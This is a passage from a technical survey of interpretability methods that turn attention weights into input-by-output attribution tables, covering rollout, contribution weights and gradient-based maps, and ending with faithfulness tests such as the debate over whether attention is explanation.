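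### Accuracy lost and traceability gained

The cost in accuracy varies widely between tasks. The last two rows of this table show the same design with different settings.

| Design and task | Measure | Unrestricted model | Traceable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive mixture, prescriptions | Percentage error | 32.79 | 33.85 |
| Attentive mixture, cancer types | Misclassified | 1.10% | 2.16% |
| Masked network, Spotify skips | Accuracy | 72.2% | 70.9% |
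| Masked network, Deezer skips | Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| Sum-of-Parts, photographs | Misclassified | 9.7% | 26.7% |
| Neural Additive Experts, house prices, weak penalty | Root mean squared error | 0.443 | 0.451 |
| Neural Additive Experts, house prices, strong penalty | Root mean squared error | 0.443 | 0.582 |

One point of accuracy is a small loss for a music service that wants to know why people skip songs. In the cancer task, the number of errors roughly doubled, though from a low level. The Deezer comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy lost to masking, because the unrestricted network had hidden layers twice as large.

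You et al. explain why strict separation can cause errors. Suppose the output is $x_1 x_2$ and both inputs are 1. Adding either input alone to a baseline of zero changes nothing, so each should have a score of 0. But adding both raises the output to 1, so the two scores should also sum to 1. No pair of separate scores can meet these conditions, but a score for a single group containing both inputs can account for the change. They prove that models with one term per feature must make errors on such functions, while models with suitable groups can avoid them.

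Gates that receive all the inputs can also represent such interactions, which is why the leak improves accuracy. Xiong and colleagues measured this trade-off between separation and accuracy. Their network gives each input several experts, uses a gate that receives all inputs to choose among them, and adds up one result $o_i$ per input. A penalty makes the experts for the same input more alike, so the gate's choice has less effect. They score separation by the share of the variance of $o_i$ that $x_i$ alone explains, averaged over inputs. With the weak penalty in the table, this score was 0.56, so much of the variation in a typical input's result came from other inputs. With the strong penalty, the score was 1.00, but the error was 29% higher than with the weak one. At an intermediate setting, the score was 0.90 and the error was 0.515.

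For a network with several outputs, computing the same score for each cell of the table would show which cells are trustworthy. The experts of input $i$ also limit $o_i$, which must lie between the lowest and highest values they return, whatever the other inputs are.

Since 2025, research on separated inputs has continued mainly in models like these two. Sum-of-Parts (You et al.), presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, selects groups of image patches, runs an existing network on each group with the rest of the image masked, and takes a weighted sum of the predictions. The researchers used it to estimate two properties of the universe from maps of its matter, with separate weights for each property. Large empty regions had an average weight of 50.7% for the density of matter and 41.5% for how unevenly matter is spread, while dense clusters had 34.0% and 28.5%. These four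 averages form a small input-by-output table. Each group's prediction uses only the patches in that group, though the choice of patches still depends on the whole image.

Other recent mixtures of experts divide the work differently. *CausalMoE* (2026) also looks for Granger-causal links, but its four experts specialise in types of pattern, such as shapes or frequencies, so an expert's weight does not identify an input. *ReMoE* (2026), which forecasts how people's movements recover after disasters, had to use a gradient-based version of SHAP to find out which of 16 features determined the gate's weights. Features describing the recovery so far accounted for 38.4% of the total, the context for 31.4% and the disaster's impact for 30.2%.

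## Turning weights into a table of inputs by outputs

A network with attention layers produces an array of attention weights with separate axes for records, layers, heads, outputs and positions. An input-by-output table has one axis for input groups and one for outputs. The analyst has to decide how to combine the remaining axes, and each decision can change which input ranks first.

### The procedure and its array shapes

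The steps are to collect the weights, combine the attention heads, group the positions, correct for what the weights multiply, and normalise. The correction has to come before the heads are combined if there are several of them, because each attention head multiplies its own values. For one attention layer whose result goes directly to linear output heads, the calculation takes four lines:

```python
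import numpy as np

def input_by_output(alpha, value, beta, member, scale):
    # alpha  (B, H, M, N)  weights: records, attention heads, outputs, positions
    # value  (B, H, N, D)  values after the output projection
    # beta   (M, D)        coefficients of each output head
    # member (N, G)        1 where a position belongs to an input group
    # scale  (M,)          for example, each output's standard deviation
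    effect = np.einsum("bhnd,md->bhmn", value, beta)   # correct
    parts = (alpha * effect).sum(axis=1)               # combine attention heads
    table = np.einsum("bmn,ng->bgm", parts, member)    # group positions
    return table / scale                               # normalise: (B, G, M)
```

The array `effect` holds how much each position would add to each output if its weight were one. Setting all its entries to $1/H$ and `scale` to one gives a table of raw weights, averaged over attention heads. If all outputs use the same attention weights, `alpha` has length 1 on its third axis, and NumPy repeats it for every output.

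The axes are easy to confuse because their order varies. In the source code of Inseq, a library for explaining text-generating models, arrays of cross-attention weights have inputs (source positions) before outputs (target positions), while the designs described earlier put outputs first. Softmax weights sum to one over the inputs, so summing along each axis shows which one holds the inputs.

Padding can distort the totals. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a text classifier whose softmax runs over the maximum document length, including the empty positions after the last word. The weights on the real words of a short document therefore sum to less than one. The table then needs a row for padding, unless the designer masks those positions before the softmax.

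When a network produces its outputs one after another, the columns can also be off by one. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) compared the weights of a German-to-English translation network with word alignments made by people. In the early layers, the largest weight usually fell on the source of the word the decoder had just received, not the word it was about to produce. Matching the second layer's weights to the received word gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%, while matching weights to the word about to be produced gave 47.7% in the best layer.

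### Combining attention heads

The usual description of a Transformer layer joins the results of its attention heads end to end and multiplies them by one matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding the results:

$$W_O \begin{pmatrix} r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_H \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)} r_h$$

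The layer's result is therefore a weighted sum of projected values over attention heads and positions. The weights determine which positions the information comes from, but its content depends on the value and output matrices.

Averaging the weights over heads ignores this second part. Suppose two heads each put a weight of 0.9 on albumin, and its projected value changes an output by +1 in the first head and −1 in the second. The average weight is 0.9, but the contributions, +0.9 and −0.9, cancel out. Taking the largest weight in any head doesn't help, and the results no longer sum to one. In a film-review example from Lopardo and colleagues, both the average and the maximum ranked "popular" as the most important word, unlike all the other explanations they tried.

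Choosing one attention head to represent each output is also risky. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studied Transformers trained on sequences governed by several independent factors. The networks stored the factors separately, but their attention heads did not have to specialize by factor, because the task constrains only the heads' total contribution. This supports summing contributions over heads to explain an output.

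### Groups of different sizes

In Ribeiro's gating example, input A supplies 64 internal features and input B supplies 32, so a large sum of weights for A may only reflect its size. Suppose that for one output the weights on A sum to 0.60 and those on B to 0.40:

| Statistic | Input A, 64 features | Input B, 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Mean weight | 0.0094 | 0.0125 |
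| Share under uniform weights | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Sum divided by uniform share | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Input A has the larger sum, but input B is ahead on the other two measures. For a group $g$ among $N$ positions, the ratio in the last row is

$$r_g = \frac{\sum_{n \in g} \alpha_n}{|g| / N}$$

This ratio is the mean weight multiplied by $N$, so both rank the groups within a record in the same order. The ratio is better for comparing records, because the mean weight falls as documents get longer.

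Both can hide a decisive word in a long section. Suppose a discharge note has 1,485 tokens, of which the hospital course occupies 990. If one word there has a weight of 0.50 and the other 989 share 0.05, the section's ratio is 0.55 divided by 0.667, or 0.83. This is below the uniform level of 1, even though one word has half the total weight. Reporting the largest single weight along with the sum and the ratio reveals such cases. Contributions don't need a correction for group size because they are parts of a total, so a group's contribution is the sum of its members'.

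Group boundaries may not match the positions either. CAML, the medical-coding network, assigns weights to ten-word windows, so nine windows straddle each boundary between two long sections. The analyst has to assign these windows to one section, split their weights between the two, or list them separately.

### Learning one weight for each section

A network can also learn weights for whole sections. In the design of Moradi Fard, Sorrolla Bayod and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Section Weights for Multi-Label Document Classification*, a language model reads each section of an article separately and returns a vector $z_k$ of 768 numbers. Two small layers, $f$ and $g$, turn this vector into a score:

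$$w_k = \mathrm{softmax}_k\bigl(\mathrm{relu}(g(\mathrm{relu}(f(z_k))))\bigr), \qquad y = \sum_k w_k z_k$$

Relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The softmax runs over sections, so under uniform attention a title and a 200-word abstract would each get a weight of one half, regardless of length. Reading the sections separately also keeps them from mixing before the weights are applied.

Moradi Fard and colleagues trained the network on 306,114 articles from a public preprint server, labeled with 18 subject classes, and on 120,000 articles from the publisher Elsevier, labeled with 52. Macro-averaged F1 was 94.8% on the preprints and 58.0% on the Elsevier articles, compared with 94.4% and 56.7% for a similar network without section weights. The abstract had the largest average weight, but the researchers did not test whether removing it would change the predictions more than removing any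 other section.

All the labels share these section weights, so they fill only one column. Giving $g$ one output per label would produce a full table. With 52 labels, that layer would grow from 257 parameters to 13,364, and each label would also need its own weighted sum and output head. Moradi Fard and colleagues did not try this. In HiLAT, multiplying each label's chunk weights by its token weights gives token weights that sum to one over the document.

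### An exact split for one-layer label attention

In CAML, the correction for what the weights multiply is exact. Each code's score before the sigmoid is linear in the document vector $v_\ell$, so substituting the weighted sum for $v_\ell$ in the equations of Mullenbach and colleagues gives

$$\beta_\ell^{\top} v_\ell + b_\ell = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_{\ell n}\,(\beta_\ell^{\top} h_n) + b_\ell$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one text window to one code. In this invented example for a pneumonia code, the bias $b_\ell$ is −1:

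| Passage | Weight | $\beta_\ell^{\top} h_n$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Pneumonia ruled out | 0.60 | −4 | −2.40 |
| Antibiotics started | 0.15 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Filler | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions sum to −0.90, so the score is −1.90 and the probability is 0.13. The phrase "pneumonia ruled out" has a negative contribution, so it lowers the score. A heat map of the weights would still highlight it, and a reader might take it as support for the code.

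The split is exact but not unique. A second network whose values of $\beta_\ell^{\top} h_n$ are 5 higher at every position and whose bias is 5 lower would make the same prediction for every document, because the attention weights sum to one. But the contributions in this example would become 1.60, 0.60, 1.65 and 0.25, and the passage ruling out pneumonia would now seem to support the code.

Subtracting a reference value $c_\ell$, such as the average of $\beta_\ell^{\top} h_n$ over ordinary text, solves this problem:

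$$\sum_n \alpha_{\ell n}\,(\beta_\ell^{\top} h_n) + b_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell n}\,(\beta_\ell^{\top} h_n - c_\ell) + (b_\ell + c_\ell)$$

Both networks then have the same contributions, and the sign of each contribution shows whether that passage raises the score more or less than ordinary text would. The choice of reference should appear with the table.

For all 8,922 codes and a note of average length, the correction takes about 662 million multiplications, as many as computing the attention scores. The contributions add up to the score, not the probability, because the sigmoid is nonlinear. They also differ from the effect of deleting a passage, as in the toy network with two outputs. Deleting "pneumonia ruled out" and letting the softmax redistribute its weight would raise the score by 4.65, not the 2.40 its contribution implies.

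### Vector norms

In a deeper network, more layers follow the attention layer, so there is no single vector $\beta_\ell$ to multiply by. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of what each position adds to the layer's result. They write the result at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

and use the norm $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ in place of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. For several attention heads, they add the vectors first and then take the norm, $\lVert \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j) \rVert$, so that opposite vectors can cancel.

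They applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts large weights on a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors $f(x)$ that those weights multiply are short. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for this token and −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but almost none with its weight (0.06).

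In the translation network, replacing weights with norms reduced the best layer's alignment error from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two conventional alignment tools, fast_align and GIZA++, had errors of 28.4% and 21.0%. These comparisons measure agreement with human alignments, so they don't show what the translations depended on.

### Contribution weights

A long vector may still contribute little if other vectors cancel it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for direction by projecting each position's vector onto the layer's result $o_i$. With $\tilde v_j$ as the projected value, the contribution weight is

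$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

These numbers sum to one because the vectors $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ sum to $o_i$. A negative number means that the position's contribution opposes the layer's result.

In an invented example, an attention layer returns two numbers. Output 1 is the first of them and output 2 is the second:

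| Item | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Norm | Contribution weight | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | (−2, 2) | (−0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | (0, 7) | (0, 1.4) | 1.40 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | | (1.4, 2.0) | 4.25 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Items A and C have the same contribution weight, but A contributes only to output 1 and C only to output 2. Contribution weights describe the layer's result as a whole, so they are the same for every output that uses it. Norms have the same limitation, and they add up to 4.25, which is more than the 2.44 length of the layer's result.

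Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four language models with seven to eight billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They ranked tokens in four ways: by the weight alone, the weight times the norm, that product divided by the norm of the layer's result, and the absolute contribution weight. They then set the projected values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. On a set of mathematics problems, ranking by the weight alone worked worst, and ranking by the absolute contribution weight worked best for every model and removal rate. Removing the top tokens in the contribution-weight ranking did the most damage, and removing its bottom tokens did the least.

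Direction accounted for most of the improvement. In the Llama model, for all tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying them by the norm raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%.

The main test did not remove attention sinks, which are tokens at or near the start of a text that collect a lot of weight. In the Llama model, the first token had an average attention weight of 0.708 but a contribution weight of 0.142. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while removing tokens by contribution weight damaged them more gradually. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens damaged the Qwen model early under most measures, because it has several sinks that those measures rank low.

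The test also suits contribution weights because it removes a value by setting it to zero with frozen weights, the rule under which contributions and influence agree most closely. The rankings used absolute values, so the test does not show whether the signs are right.

### Projecting onto a chosen output

Replacing the layer's result with the direction that an output head uses gives a separate column for each output, as in the last two columns of the example. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, did this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that received two conflicting instructions in each prompt. The output was the model's raw score for the first word of its reply. If $w_y$ is the vector that turns the final hidden state into that score, token $t$ contributes

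$$C_t = \sum_{l,h} \bigl\langle w_y,\; \alpha_t^{(l,h)}\, \tilde v_t^{(l,h)} \bigr\rangle$$

over all layers $l$ and attention heads $h$. Zeng summed the contributions of the tokens in each instruction to get $C_A$ and $C_B$, which amounts to a table with two input groups and one output. When one instruction came from the operator of the system and the other from the user, the two sums had opposite signs in 25.6% of prompts. When both came from the user and one had the support of a majority of people, they did so in 16.4%.

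Zeng reports each sum as a share, $S_A = C_A / (C_A + C_B)$. These shares can mislead when the contributions have opposite signs. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 give shares of 30 and −29. Contributions of 1 and −2 give shares of −1 and 2, so the instruction that raised the score has a negative share. Dividing by $|C_A| + |C_B|$ instead preserves the original signs and keeps each share between −1 and 1.

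The contributions also cover only part of the score. They include what each attention layer adds directly to the final position, but not how later layers transform it. They leave out the feed-forward layers and do not account for mixing in earlier layers.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace weights through several layers by treating them as proportions. Let $V_l$ contain the vectors at layer $l$ and $W_l$ the attention weights, averaged over attention heads. With only the attention layer and its skip connection, the next layer's vectors are

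$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_l V_l = (W_l + I)V_l$$

Each row of $W_l + I$ sums to two. Halving it gives the matrix $A_l$, and multiplying these matrices from the last layer to the first gives the rollout $R$:

$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each entry of $R$ is a sum over all paths from an input to a final position, with the weights multiplied along each path.

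In a two-layer example, positions 1 and 2 hold inputs, and position 3 holds a summary token that feeds the outputs. In the first layer, position 1 puts all its weight on input 2, and the other positions put all theirs on themselves. In the second layer, the summary token puts 0.8 on position 1 and 0.2 on position 2. The first-layer matrix and the summary token's row in the second layer are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (A_2)_3 = (0.4,\; 0.1,\; 0.5)$$

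Their product is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The last entry belongs to the summary token's own starting vector, which is the same for every record. Dropping it and rescaling the other two gives 0.4 for input 1 and 0.6 for input 2. The last layer's weights were 0.8 for position 1 and 0.2 for position 2. Rollout reverses this ranking because half of what position 1 holds came from input 2.

That result assumes that the skip connection and the attention layer supply half each. Kobayashi and colleagues later measured the share from other positions in BERT at 18.8%. With weights of 0.19 for the attention layer and 0.81 for the skip connection, the same calculation gives 0.65 for input 1 and 0.35 for input 2, so input 1 ranks first again.

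Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer Transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. These changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. For a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13, respectively.

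"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also proposes attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from the output position to each input. In the two-layer example, the flows are 0.4 to input 1 and 0.5 to input 2. In the last layer, flow gave correlations similar to those of rollout, but it takes much longer to compute. With $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, the paper gives running times that grow as $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. For 12 layers and 512 tokens, that is about 3 million steps for rollout and 10 trillion for flow.

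Rollout leaves out the values, the feed-forward layers and the signs of the contributions. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) criticises rollout's assumption that information flows linearly. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to a regression network, therefore describes its results only as propagation through attention, not as the exact path of the hidden states. In language models that generate text from left to right, earlier tokens have more chances to receive attention, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting for this before applying rollout.

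For a multi-output network, rollout's main limitation is that it does not depend on which output the user asks about. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout gives the same map whichever class has the highest score. If forty output heads use the same summary token, all forty columns of the table are identical. Rollout is more useful when each output has its own attention on top of a shared encoder. Multiplying the $M \times N$ matrix of per-output weights by the encoder's $N \times N$ rollout then gives each output its own column and at least partly accounts for mixing.

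### Gradient-weighted attention

A gradient has to start from a particular output, so it can give each output its own map even if all of them share the attention weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each weight by the derivative of the chosen output $y_t$ with respect to that weight. They then set negative products to zero and average over attention heads:

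$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\bigr], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A}$$

In the example with items A, B and C, the derivative of output 1 with respect to each item's weight is the first number in that item's value: 4, −2 and 0. Multiplying these by the weights gives 2.0, −0.6 and 0, which are exactly the items' contributions to output 1. For output 2, the products are 0, 0.6 and 1.4, so the same weights give a different column for each output.

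Setting negative products to zero then removes B's −0.6 from the first column, which raises the column's sum from 1.4 to 2.0. An analyst who wants signs can keep the negative products in a one-layer network. With several attention heads, the result also depends on whether negative products are set to zero before or after averaging across heads. Products of +1 and −1 in two heads average 0.5 if the −1 is set to zero first, but 0 if they are averaged first.

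For a stack of self-attention layers, the relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each layer updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The added identity plays the same role as in rollout. *GMAR* (2025) also combines rollout with gradients, but uses the gradients to weight each attention head before multiplying the layers. AttInGrad, a method for medical coding, multiplies attention weights by gradient-based scores of the inputs.

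In an encoder-decoder network such as DETR, information also passes from the encoder's image positions to the decoder's object queries. Chefer and colleagues keep a separate matrix $R^{de}$ with one row per query and one column per image position. It starts at zero, and each layer in which queries attend to the image updates it:

$$R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + (\bar R^{dd})^{\top}\, \bar A\, \bar R^{ee}$$

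The matrix $\bar R^{ee}$ tracks mixing among the image positions, and $\bar R^{dd}$ tracks exchanges among the queries. The method normalises both so that a position's own information counts as much as that from all other positions combined. Row $j$ of the final $R^{de}$ is the map for object $j$, computed with gradients that start from that object's class score. The method therefore accounts for some of the leakage between outputs that DETR's direct weights miss.

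Chefer and colleagues turned these maps into outlines of the detected objects in 5,000 photographs. Average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the outlines match the real objects, was 13.1 for their method, 5.6 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.1 for rollout. An outline counted as correct if its overlap with the real object was at least 20%, instead of the usual 50%, and small objects were left out. Maps that cover the whole object also score higher, even though a detector may rely on an edge or on the background.

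A removal test on an image classifier showed a smaller difference. Chefer and colleagues removed image patches from most to least relevant and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The area was 24.0 for the last layer's attention weights, 20.1 for rollout and 17.3 for gradient-weighted attention. Starting the gradient from the correct class instead of the predicted one lowered the result for gradient-weighted attention to 16.7.

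### Relevance propagation

The older method by the same researchers, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), also starts from a chosen output. It gives that output a relevance of one and all the others zero. It then passes the relevance backwards through every layer, dividing it among the layer's inputs in proportion to how much each contributed. Where a layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, only positive terms count. If a unit's value of 2 came from terms of 3, 1 and −2, the first two inputs receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance, and the third receives none.

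Skip connections need another rule because they add two large vectors that may nearly cancel. If the two parts are 101 and −100, their sum is 1, and a proportional division would give them relevances of 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues rescale the totals of the two parts by their absolute sizes, to 0.502 and 0.498. The relevances still sum to one and stay small, but the second is no longer negative.

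The relevance $R^{(l)}$ that reaches each attention layer then takes the place of the weight in the gradient formula:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A^{(l)} \odot R^{(l)})^+\bigr]$$

The final map is the summary token's row in the product of these matrices over all layers. Relevance sums to one at each layer, but the final map's entries do not sum to one or to the output, because the last steps multiply by gradients, discard negative products and add identity matrices.

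In the image test, this method scored 17.0 with the predicted class and 16.0 with the correct one, close to the results of gradient-weighted attention. It requires a custom version of every layer in the network, while gradient-weighted attention requires only the attention weights and their gradients. Chefer and colleagues conclude from such results that the relevance step is unnecessary.

### Signs, totals and costs

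The table below compares the methods for a network with $M$ outputs. The third column shows whether a method can distinguish outputs that share all their attention weights.

| Method | Signs | Separates outputs with shared weights | Sum over inputs | Cost for one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | No | No | One | One forward run |
| Exact split, as in CAML | Yes | Yes | The score minus the constant | One forward run and $M \times N$ products |
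| Vector norms | No | No | No fixed total | One forward run and the projected values |
| Contribution weights | Yes, relative to the layer's result | No | One | One forward run and the projected values |
| Projection onto an output | Yes | Yes | The direct part of the score from attention | One forward run and $M$ projections |
| Rollout | No | No | One | One forward run and one matrix product per layer |
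| Gradient-weighted attention | No | Yes | No fixed total | One forward run and $M$ backward passes |
| Relevance propagation | No | Yes | No fixed total | One forward run, $M$ backward passes and $M$ relevance passes |

Running one backward pass per output is practical for 37 forecasts per patient, but with 8,922 medical codes it makes sense to run them only for the codes that apply to a note. If the output heads are linear and come directly after the attention layer, the exact split gives signs and correct totals for all the codes in one forward pass.

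## Testing whether the weights track influence

An analyst can test whether an input-by-output table of weights is faithful by changing the inputs or the weights and comparing the resulting changes in the outputs with the table. Researchers developed most of these tests in 2019 on text classifiers, many of them recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The tests are still in use, but the 2019 figures are now of historical interest because transformers have replaced recurrent networks in most uses.

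### Correlation with gradients and removal

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks on twelve tasks. Seven were two-way text classifications, such as the sentiment of film reviews or the presence of diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. Four involved answering questions about a text, and one involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For every test text, the procedure was:

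1. Record the attention weight on each word.
2. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each word, holding the weights fixed.
3. Delete each word in turn, run the whole network again and record how far the output moves.
4. Correlate the weights with the gradients and with the changes after deletion.

They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.38 means that the rankings agree on 69% of the pairs. These are some of the average results:

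| Task | Recurrent network: weights and gradients | Recurrent network: weights and deletion | Averaging network: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Newsgroup posts about hockey | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Discharge summaries with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

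The averaging network processes each word separately before the attention layer, so information from different positions does not mix. Its attention weights agreed much better with the gradients than the recurrent networks' weights did on every task. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing lowered the agreement in the recurrent networks.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion gives a correct answer to compare the weights with. Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words, so many irrelevant words in a long text can lower it even if the two rankings agree on the few words that matter. But irrelevant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between weights and deletion. They are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The weights may still have identified the top few words correctly.

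### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace's other two tests change the weights but not the text. In the shuffling test, they kept the attended vectors, reassigned the weights to random positions 100 times and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this prediction by a median of 0.006. Many other texts also had a large weight on one word and a prediction that shuffling hardly changed. But shuffling changed the predictions a lot for summaries of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the disease.

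The adversarial test searches for weights $\alpha'$ that differ as much as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ but give nearly the same prediction:

$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \bigl|\hat{y}_c(\alpha') - \hat{y}_c(\alpha)\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are and cannot exceed 0.69. The total variation distance measures how far apart two predictions are, and is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. Jain and Wallace looked for new weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the distance between predictions within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In the film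 review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was still 0.01. They argue that a heat map of the weights cannot show why the network made a prediction if a very different heat map goes with the same prediction.

Counting the free weights explains part of this result. A text of $T$ words has $T - 1$ weights that can vary freely, because the weights must sum to one. Keeping a single output fixed imposes one more condition, so the weights can change in $T - 2$ directions without affecting the prediction, as long as none becomes negative. The blood-pressure example at the start had weights of 0.665 on heart rate, 0.245 on the drug dose and 0.090 on temperature. Removing all the weight from heart rate and using 0.657 and 0.343 for the other two gives the same forecast to within rounding. The divergence between the two sets of weights is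 0.32.

An input-by-output table needs separate attention weights for each output, which makes adversarial weights (different weights that leave the output unchanged) easier to find. If 37 outputs share one set of 37 weights, only 36 of the weights are free because they must sum to 1. Keeping every output fixed imposes 37 conditions on them, so usually no alternative set exists. If each output has its own 37 weights, each set has to satisfy only one condition.

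Such weights may not discredit the original ones. The search sets the new weights directly for each text, and Jain and Wallace concede that the network's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce them. They also concede that a prediction may have several sufficient explanations.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that these experiments lacked baselines, and they supplied four.

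If a network with fixed, equal weights performs as well as one with learned attention, the task does not need attention, and replacing the weights there proves little. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), researchers therefore first compared learned attention with uniform weights and kept only the datasets on which learned attention was significantly better. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports a related check, in which the weights of trained classifiers were made uniform or shuffled. Accuracy on film reviews, originally 84.2%, fell by 2.8 points with uniform weights and 5.0 with shuffled ones. Accuracy on newsgroup posts, originally 90.9%, fell by 9.8 and 14.1 points. Most decisions on film reviews evidently did not depend on the weights, so that task is a poor choice for testing them.

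For their next baseline, they measured how much attention weights ordinarily vary between training runs by comparing eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they already varied widely, so the extreme adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for this class are less impressive. If retraining changes the attention weights but not the predictions, the original weights describe at most one network and are weak evidence about diabetes itself.

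Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights contain useful information by moving them into a simpler network, which processes each word separately and then averages the words using the fixed weights. The original weights gave better accuracy than adversarial ones, so they carry information about which words are useful for the task. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because that information would help the simpler network even if the original network did not depend on those words.

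Finally, they trained an entire second network to imitate the predictions of the first while using different weights. With predictions $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$, the loss has the form

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) - \lambda\, D(\alpha', \alpha)$$

where TVD is the total variation distance, $D$ is a divergence between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much a difference in weights counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this requires one attention layer to produce the alternative weights for every text. The second network did find different weights, but they were closer to the original than those from the search for individual texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the method to question answering and sentence inference and could not produce different weights there.

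Adversarial training changes the encoder as well as the attention weights, so it produces a different network, which may depend on different words. The existence of this second network shows that predictions alone do not determine the attention weights, but not whether the original network's weights match how much each word influences its outputs.

Jain and Wallace agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter also conclude that attention weights are not the "one true, faithful interpretation of the link" between inputs and outputs, and both pairs found tasks on which the weights matter and tasks on which they hardly do. But Jain and Wallace take the existence of an alternative set of weights as a reason not to show the heat map as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter think an output can have several explanations, and that nobody had shown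 attention to be useless as one.

### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether the weights correctly rank the influence of the vectors entering the attention layer, not how those vectors relate to the original words. Their classifiers assigned questions to one of ten topics, or reviews to one of five or ten ratings. In each test, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the later layers.

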